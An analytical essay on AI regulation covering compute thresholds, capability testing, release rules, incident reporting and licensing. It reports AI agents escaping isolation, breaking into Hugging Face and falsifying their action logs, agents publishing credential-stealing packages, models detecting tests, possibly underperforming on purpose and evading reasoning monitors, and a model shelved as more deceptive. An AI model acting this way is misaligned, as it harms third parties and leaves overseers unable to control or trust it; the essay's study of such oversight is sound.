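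Developers can also move their research into experiments too small to trigger any duty. Ten thousand runs of 10²² operations use as much computation as one run of 10²⁶, yet none would exceed even the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft. These runs could produce an algorithm that makes the next large run unnecessary. Chip monitoring might reveal that a company was running many experiments, but not what it had learned from them.

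Developers can also move training abroad. Aguirre expects companies to avoid local bans this way, so he wants the United States and China to agree on the caps. Companies have much less reason to leave over a duty to give notice than over a ban, and Europe can enforce its duty by controlling access to its market. But a developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only for its own research there has nothing to sell in Europe, so it could stay outside the AI Act while using that model to help build the next one.

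## Rules for testing

A developer can announce a training run, guard the weights and log every step, but it won't know what the finished model can do until somebody tests it.

A capability evaluation starts with a harm, such as an epidemic or a long power cut. Testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm, since they can't safely test for it directly. They try to get the model's best performance on these tasks and compare the result with a threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer takes the precautions its safety framework requires.

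Building the tasks takes the most judgment. Suppose Fenmoor wants to know whether its new model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus. It could give the model multiple-choice questions about viruses, which is cheap but tests only knowledge. It could also give one group of students the model and another a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless virus that needs similar techniques. That would take months and still wouldn't test whether a student could buy the materials without attracting attention.

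Drawing out a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, matters because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as lacking the right tools, having too little time or refusing the task. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says the company counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. If a model solves 50 tasks out of 100 and refuses 20, OpenAI records 70 percent. This is cautious, but it can make a model that refuses more often look more capable. The same commentary suggests that this may explain the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores.

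### From threshold to safeguard at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

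OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, explains how the company reached its verdict. Testers first used ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws and checks whether it can write attacks that exploit them. Astra scored 100 percent. But the model might have read about those flaws during training, a problem called contamination, and a perfect score can't show how much more a model could have done. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

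Security experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra wrote an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user complete control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

The framework then required stronger safeguards against two dangers. One was that criminals would use the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it refused 91.5 percent of the harmful requests in a set of prompts designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards, such as software that looks for misuse, were meant to catch the rest. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. The other danger was that the model would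 attack something without being asked, so OpenAI added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop it.

The threshold requires success against "many" systems, while OpenAI describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. The company had to extrapolate, and it chose the more cautious answer. A prosecutor would find it much harder to persuade a jury to extrapolate from two systems to many.

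Testing can do harm too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, but it paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its infrastructure better. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities should also require them to contain the tests.

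### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must document this testing and must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article doesn't specify a particular test or a required score.

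The Act itself doesn't require a safety framework either, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out. The Code of Practice adds the framework as a way of carrying out the Act's duties. The Code isn't binding, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

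Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and time. The Code recommends at least 20 business days with the model before release. Where appropriate, evaluators should also have a version with few safeguards, so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities.

California's SB 53 leaves nearly all of this to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, and must then follow it. On testing, the framework has to explain:

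- how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it decides whether a model has crossed them
- what safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards

Other topics include the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers. The developer must review the framework every year and summarise its risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new frontier model. New York's amended RAISE Act has almost the same list, but the text from the New York State Senate requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. The extra words give New York a better argument against a framework that covers a topic in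 one vague sentence.

#### Testing and passing

A legislature that requires tests of AI has to decide whether developers must only disclose the results or whether failing a test also restricts what they may do. American food companies, for example, must print the number of calories on a packet, but they may sell food with any number of calories. The driving test is stricter, because a learner who fails it can't drive alone.

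Under SB 53, a developer must consider its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the statute doesn't forbid deployment after a bad result. It does require the developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer commits in that framework not to release a Critical model without certain safeguards, the commitment is enforceable. The developer therefore sets its own standard for passing. Signatories of the European Code do something similar when they choose an acceptable level of risk, though the duty in Article 55 to reduce systemic risks gives the Commission grounds to challenge their choice.

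The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general block a model, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. The 2026 amendment replaced that version and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Morrison Foerster reports.

A developer that sets its own standard for passing a test can also lower it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the framework has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful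 developers would set the pace. The company therefore won't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

This argument is reasonable, and it also strongly supports putting the pass mark in a law, which would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic itself says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

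### Which harms to test for

A tester who has to find out whether a model is "dangerous" doesn't know where to begin. Even a duty that only requires testing therefore needs a list of harms, and California's list has numbers in it. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

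- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could get in much the same form from another public source. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

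The EU defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no numerical thresholds, and almost any serious social problem could fit it. The Code makes it easier to apply by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of the kinds on California's list, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

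| What a model might do | A catastrophic risk under the state laws? | One of the four risks in the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Give a terrorist group expert help with a nerve agent | Yes, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | Yes |
| Attack a power grid by itself after a hacker gives it the goal | Yes, if the damage could be large enough | Yes |
| Help a hacker who directs each step of the same attack | Probably not, because a person is supervising | Yes |
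| Mislead millions of voters | No | Yes |
| Escape its developer's control | Yes, if the harm could be large enough | Yes |

OpenAI treats people who misuse Astra's hacking skills as one of its two main dangers. Oddly, California's definition would exclude some of the worst of them because they direct each step of the attack themselves.

The numbers have little effect on testing. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 people instead of 50. Halving the threshold probably didn't change any evaluation, because no test can distinguish a model that could help kill 60 people from one that could help kill 90. The numbers matter more after an accident, when someone has to decide whether it legally counts as a catastrophe. If a model working alone stole $1,000 from each of two million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but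 a court would still have to decide whether that was a single incident.

The word "foreseeable" may cause more trouble. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless people can see how the system reached its decision. Courts usually ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so a company couldn't escape liability by refusing to look for errors. But it might escape liability if its model failed in a way that no reasonable developer would have thought to test for.

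Despite these problems, harm is much easier to define than AGI. Courts routinely count deaths and value property, and people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can agree that a nerve agent attack is a catastrophe. A definition based on harm also won't go out of date when models improve. But a developer can't count deaths before they happen, so it has to decide which abilities would make them likely, and that requires capability thresholds.

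### Capability thresholds and the return of AGI

Capability thresholds bring back some of the problem of defining AGI, and how much depends on the ability being tested. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Experts will disagree about what is significant. But testers can at least compare students who have the model with students who don't, without having to decide whether the model is also good at unrelated tasks.

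Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much closer to a definition of AGI. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). This closely resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but covers only one employer's work.

The threshold's other test is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective computation grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 18. Anthropic (2026) clarified its wording in April after readers found it unclear.

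Vague wording matters less in a framework than in a ban, because a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the extra safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra. The precursor thresholds Hernandez proposed would make developers liable, so each would need a specific test.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. That is sensible while the tests keep changing, but a regulator would need enough expertise to judge whether an argument is sound and not just well written. The company also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. An official who read only the main policy could miss what the company does to meet the legal standard.

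### How well tests measure ability

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. They find it by fitting a curve, which one can write as

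chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model completes 80 percent of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, but it completes 99 percent only of those that take about 16 minutes.

A 50 percent success rate is a convenient standard for comparing models, but it is too high for judging danger. An attacker can usually make 60 attempts to break into a system. If a model succeeds in only 5 percent of independent attempts, it has about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once in 60.

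METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, after doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

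At that pace, models soon exhaust the tests, and estimates for the best ones become very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. New tasks are expensive because skilled people have to do them first. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes

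2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates. If the longest of those tasks were four times the current horizon, the horizon would catch up with them in just over seven months. The same post predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

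*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, accounts for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, so a statute that applied at 24 hours would be hard to enforce against the model's developer. But at the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so the measurement could still give a government useful warning.

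Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

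All this concerns tasks whose answers software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are reassuring about full automation of research, but they are weak evidence about hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't.

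#### Tests and real use

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Tests can overstate or understate either one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the benchmark figures from a broader index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a large gap is plausible because real work is messier than a test.

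A regulator should worry more about tests underestimating what a model can do than overestimating it. Thousands of users with their own tools may get a model to do more than a few testers did in 20 days.

### Models that recognise a test

Many test scenarios look artificial, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model could detect evaluations. The model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests.

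A model that recognises a test may act differently because of it. It could hide an ability by failing on purpose, or hide a bad tendency by behaving well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised a trap. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

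Testers can check whether a model is failing tests on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also found in this review that the model had cheated many times. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading.

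That method needs reasoning that people or other models can read. Forkast reports that Astra's reasoning is more opaque than its predecessor's, and that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams have publicly said they are deeply concerned about the decline. Monitoring only a model's actions works better on Astra than on Sol, which helps to catch misconduct. But this kind of monitoring would have more trouble catching a deliberately wrong answer, since an honest mistake can look exactly the same.

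### What a clean result is worth

A clean result shows that particular testers, with certain tools and limited time, didn't get one version of a model to do something dangerous. Suppose Fenmoor runs 300 tests like OpenAI's and its model never goes after a forbidden target. By the statistical rule of thumb for clean samples, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent. If customers' agents had a million similar opportunities in a year, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 attempts. Even this figure assumes that the model behaves the same with customers as in tests.

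A bad test result is much stronger evidence than a clean one. When Astra wrote a working attack on a hardened browser, that proved it could do so, without any statistical argument. Tests are therefore better suited to a law that requires more precautions after a bad result than to one that accepts a clean result as proof of safety.

Defenders of a duty to test can fairly reply that without tests the regulator would know even less, since it would have only a figure for training compute and the company's assurances. OpenAI's imperfect tests led it to restrict Astra's hacking abilities before the public could use them, and uncovered two flaws that the software's maintainers can now fix. A flawed test can also show change if developers run it on successive models under the same conditions, much as METR's trend is more reliable than its individual horizons.

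Regulators would learn much more from such tests if they received more than the scores. They would need to know how much time the model had, which tools it could use, how often it refused, and whether it wrote anything suggesting that it had detected that it was being tested.

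## Rules for release

Release looks like the easiest step of development to regulate, because a company picks the day on which it releases a model and usually announces it. A training run may have no clear end, and people can argue about what a test score means. Product safety law has long relied on a similar date. A toy maker can build what it likes in its own workshop, and most of the rules apply once it starts selling.

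However, a model can do a great deal before it goes on sale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A developer can also give a model to twenty customers instead of everybody, change it every few weeks, or publish weights it can't take back. Lawmakers have to decide which of these count as release.

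### What counts as release

Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving someone the model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so outside testers can have it before the duties of release begin. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition.

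Under the EU AI Act, "placing on the market" means that a provider first supplies a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" applies only to AI systems and means supplying a system to a customer for first use, or for the provider's own use in the EU. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is what a company builds around the weights so that people can use them.

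| Case | "Deploy" (California, New York) | "Placing on the market" (EU, models) | "Putting into service" (EU, systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the model through a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty chosen companies use it on their own software | Yes | Yes, if it reaches a partner in the EU | Yes, on the same condition |
| Only the developer's staff use it | No | Disputed | Probably, if staff in the EU use it |
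| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | Not by itself, because weights alone aren't a system |

Neither state sets a minimum number of users, so a single customer is enough. A developer might try to get around this by calling its customers testers, but a bank that spends three months repairing its software with the model and then sends back a page of comments has mainly been using the model rather than testing it.

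#### Use inside the company

The two state laws don't treat internal use as deployment, but they require a large developer's safety framework to cover it. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a developer can reduce what it reports to California by assessing less.

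Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act often covers internal use, though this is an open question. A model's weights can't do much until somebody connects them to tools, so a company that wants useful work from an internal model will build it into a system, such as a coding agent. The Act's preamble says that when a provider puts such a system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

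The same part of the preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, if the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts AI made and used solely for scientific research and development. A model that helps build Fenmoor's next chatbot looks fairly essential to a product, but Fenmoor would call the work research.

Whether the research exemption applies may depend largely on the word "solely". If Fenmoor's lawyers also used the model to draft contracts, Fenmoor would find it hard to claim the exemption. A specialised model used only to improve other models would be more likely to qualify, though it's the kind of internal model that worries people most.

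### The report on release day

Both states require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

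A developer can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removes and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

The weakness of these reports is that a developer can publish them "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so an official in Sacramento may first read about an alarming test result after customers have started using the model. The company can still withdraw the model if it runs it on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

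New York does impose one condition in advance. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement includes the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but no information about the model.

A developer might want to give a model quietly to a few companies so that they can repair their defences before criminals learn what it can do. The state laws rely on redaction in such cases. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill with three tiers of developer, would instead let the developer postpone the public report if it sent the report to the Commerce Department at once.

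### When the model changes

The state laws require another report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, and the developer's framework explains what that means. Suppose Fenmoor updates its model every month, and each update raises its score on a hacking test by three points. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the score has risen by 36 points. Fenmoor's framework could account for the total increase by comparing each version with the last one that had a full report, instead of with last month's.

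Some important changes don't alter the weights. Fenmoor could let the model control a web browser, or give it ten times as much computing time for each answer. It could also publish weights it had kept on its own servers. On an ordinary reading, none of these changes produces a modified version of the model, so the state laws may not require a new report. Yet publishing the weights may be the most important decision Fenmoor ever makes about the model, because it lets anybody remove the safeguards.

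The FRONTIER Act handles this better. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or enabling a new kind of fine-tuning. The change must also make a new risk assessment necessary. That is rather circular, since a developer may need an assessment to find out whether one is necessary, but the Commerce Department would have to publish criteria within 180 days.

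### Reporting accidents

After release, the main duty is to report when something goes wrong.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer decides, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
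| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Much the same as California, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |

California, New York and the federal bill shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also seems to start counting earlier than California, because a developer can have good reason to believe an incident has occurred before it has finished investigating.

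The Hugging Face break-in shows how much these definitions can miss. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and some 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified the records of their actions. Nobody was injured, so California's rules on stolen weights and loss of control didn't apply. The falsified records look like the kind of deception SB 53 covers, but the law applies only if they demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a company's lawyers could dispute for a long time. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure for the internal model.

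The EU's rule fitted the incident almost as badly. Legislators wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. "Property" in that definition appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of serious incidents, but they don't bind the courts. The rule was easier to apply because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

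OpenAI reported the break-in to the Commission, but it did not report an earlier incident, in May. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the rule may partly explain why OpenAI reported one incident and not the other.

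California deliberately chose a narrow definition of an incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed state officials to recommend a broader definition. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattacks, and any case where a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training.

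Engineers can observe these events, so they are much better triggers than a judgment about catastrophic risk. But the category for getting around controls is probably too wide. Models in training find small ways to cheat all the time, and an office that received ten thousand reports of harmless cheating might overlook the one about a break-in. The state could let developers report minor cases as monthly totals and keep the 15-day report for cases where a model reached something outside the company.

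### The bar that New York dropped

The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, required developers to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a frontier model, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called this obligation "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe the risks.

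The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed the original article, including the bar, and replaced it with one that has no such prohibition. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so the bar never applied to anyone.

The remaining duty is to follow a framework that the developer writes for itself. If Fenmoor promises that its board will "carefully consider" the test results, it can keep that promise by holding a board meeting, whatever the results show.

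Courts often decide what is unreasonable, so New York's original standard wasn't hopelessly vague. But to stop a release, an attorney general would have needed to prove the risk of something unprecedented, perhaps with evidence the developer had only just published. The rule would probably have served mainly as a ground for penalties afterwards. A company's safety staff could also have cited it when arguing with colleagues who wanted to launch.

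### Reporting or licensing

A developer with a duty to report decides when to release a model and then tells the government, while one that needs a licence must wait for the government to decide. Licensing can therefore prevent a disaster that reporting would not, but it also delays every harmless model.

Suppose an agency takes 90 days to review each model, and one model in fifty is dangerous enough to refuse. For each dangerous model it stops, it delays 49 others by three months. The delay would be well worth it if the dangerous model could help somebody start an epidemic, but not if the worst it could do was give bad tax advice. The agency would also make mistakes, because it would rely on tests that can miss what a model is able to do.

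The case for a licence is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. If a company sells access to a model and a report reveals a problem, the government can order the company to stop selling it. The government can't recall published weights from everyone who has downloaded them, so refusing a licence is only useful before release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer wouldn't need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to explain the basis for the order and what would end it. The order would cover modified versions of the model and bind the developer, its affiliates, its successors and anyone knowingly working with them. It would not bind unconnected people who had already downloaded the weights.

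Congress hasn't passed the bill. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Free speech and prior restraint

A licence to release a model raises a constitutional problem in the United States that a licence to run a power station doesn't. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops people from publishing something instead of penalising them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), who support AI licensing, consider how courts might treat it in *Governing AI R&D*.

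#### Whether a model is speech

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, an academic challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. Federal courts sided with him in the 1990s because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, though the decision doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but people don't read a trillion weights to learn someone's ideas.

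They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, so regulators can take less comfort from their conclusion about weights. AI companies would certainly compare rules on releasing weights to the licensing of printing presses. A government that licensed presses could say that a press is only a machine, but it would still be controlling what people could print.

#### What a licence would need

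If a court treated a model as speech, an outright ban on publishing it would be very hard to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only if publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

Courts apply a less strict test to licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Other cases require clear standards for denying a license.

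An AI licence modelled on drug approval would clash with *Freedman*, because a drug company has to prove that its product is safe. Mark and Scher list the government's burden among the safeguards but also want developers to demonstrate safety, and they don't fully reconcile the two. One possible way is to follow American merger law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. To stop the merger, officials have to make their case in court. A similar rule for AI would give the regulator time to read the developer's assessment before release, without letting it block a release by doing nothing.

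#### The replies

The government's best reply to a free-speech objection is that it would be regulating what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is partly speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Courts apply a fairly lenient test, called intermediate scrutiny, when a rule doesn't depend on what the speech says.

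Some safety tests depend on what a model says. An evaluator who checks whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has to read the explanation. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, as xAI wants in its challenge to California's data law. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was coming. They think help with biological weapons would fit that precedent well, but that some judges may find loss of control too abstract. A court might then uphold a licence requirement aimed at biological weapons but strike down one aimed at loss of control, the danger that many supporters of licensing care about most.

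In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way nuclear tests had demonstrated the bomb's. A government lawyer could now describe the Hugging Face break-in to a judge, which would help to show that loss of control isn't science fiction, though the break-in was a long way from a catastrophe.

Published weights are the hardest case, because the free-speech claim and the safety argument are both at their strongest. A researcher who puts a model online for free is much more like an author than a company selling a service is. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published much of the material. A court may accept a prior restraint if the danger is great enough, but the restraint is useless once somebody else publishes,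 and a foreign developer could publish a similar model at any time.

Mark and Scher expect slow federal rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech. They may be right, since an agency could spend a year writing rules for a kind of model that developers had already replaced.

### Two models that companies held back

Companies made the most important release decisions of 2026 under their own rules. In April, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding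 them. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

SB 53 was already in force. The selected organisations were third parties using the model, so if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the limited release counted as a deployment and required a transparency report. Anthropic published a system card for the model, so the law probably had little effect. It would also have allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone in April with the same system card.

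A licence requirement would have applied to a competitor with an equally capable model and fewer scruples. It could also have given the public some say in which organisations got protection first. Anthropic made that choice alone, and a hospital network it left out had nowhere to appeal. But an agency might have taken longer than Anthropic did to give anyone access to the model, while attackers kept using the tools they had.

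OpenAI made its decision later in development. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

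Because OpenAI never deployed GPT-6.1 Astra, the state laws didn't require a transparency report on it. Requiring a licence for release would have added nothing either, since a company that decides against release has no reason to apply. It would have mattered mainly if OpenAI had decided to release the model, perhaps because a rival was about to launch, since an agency could then have refused the licence. Under SB 53, California could have acted only if the release broke OpenAI's published framework or the company misled people about it.

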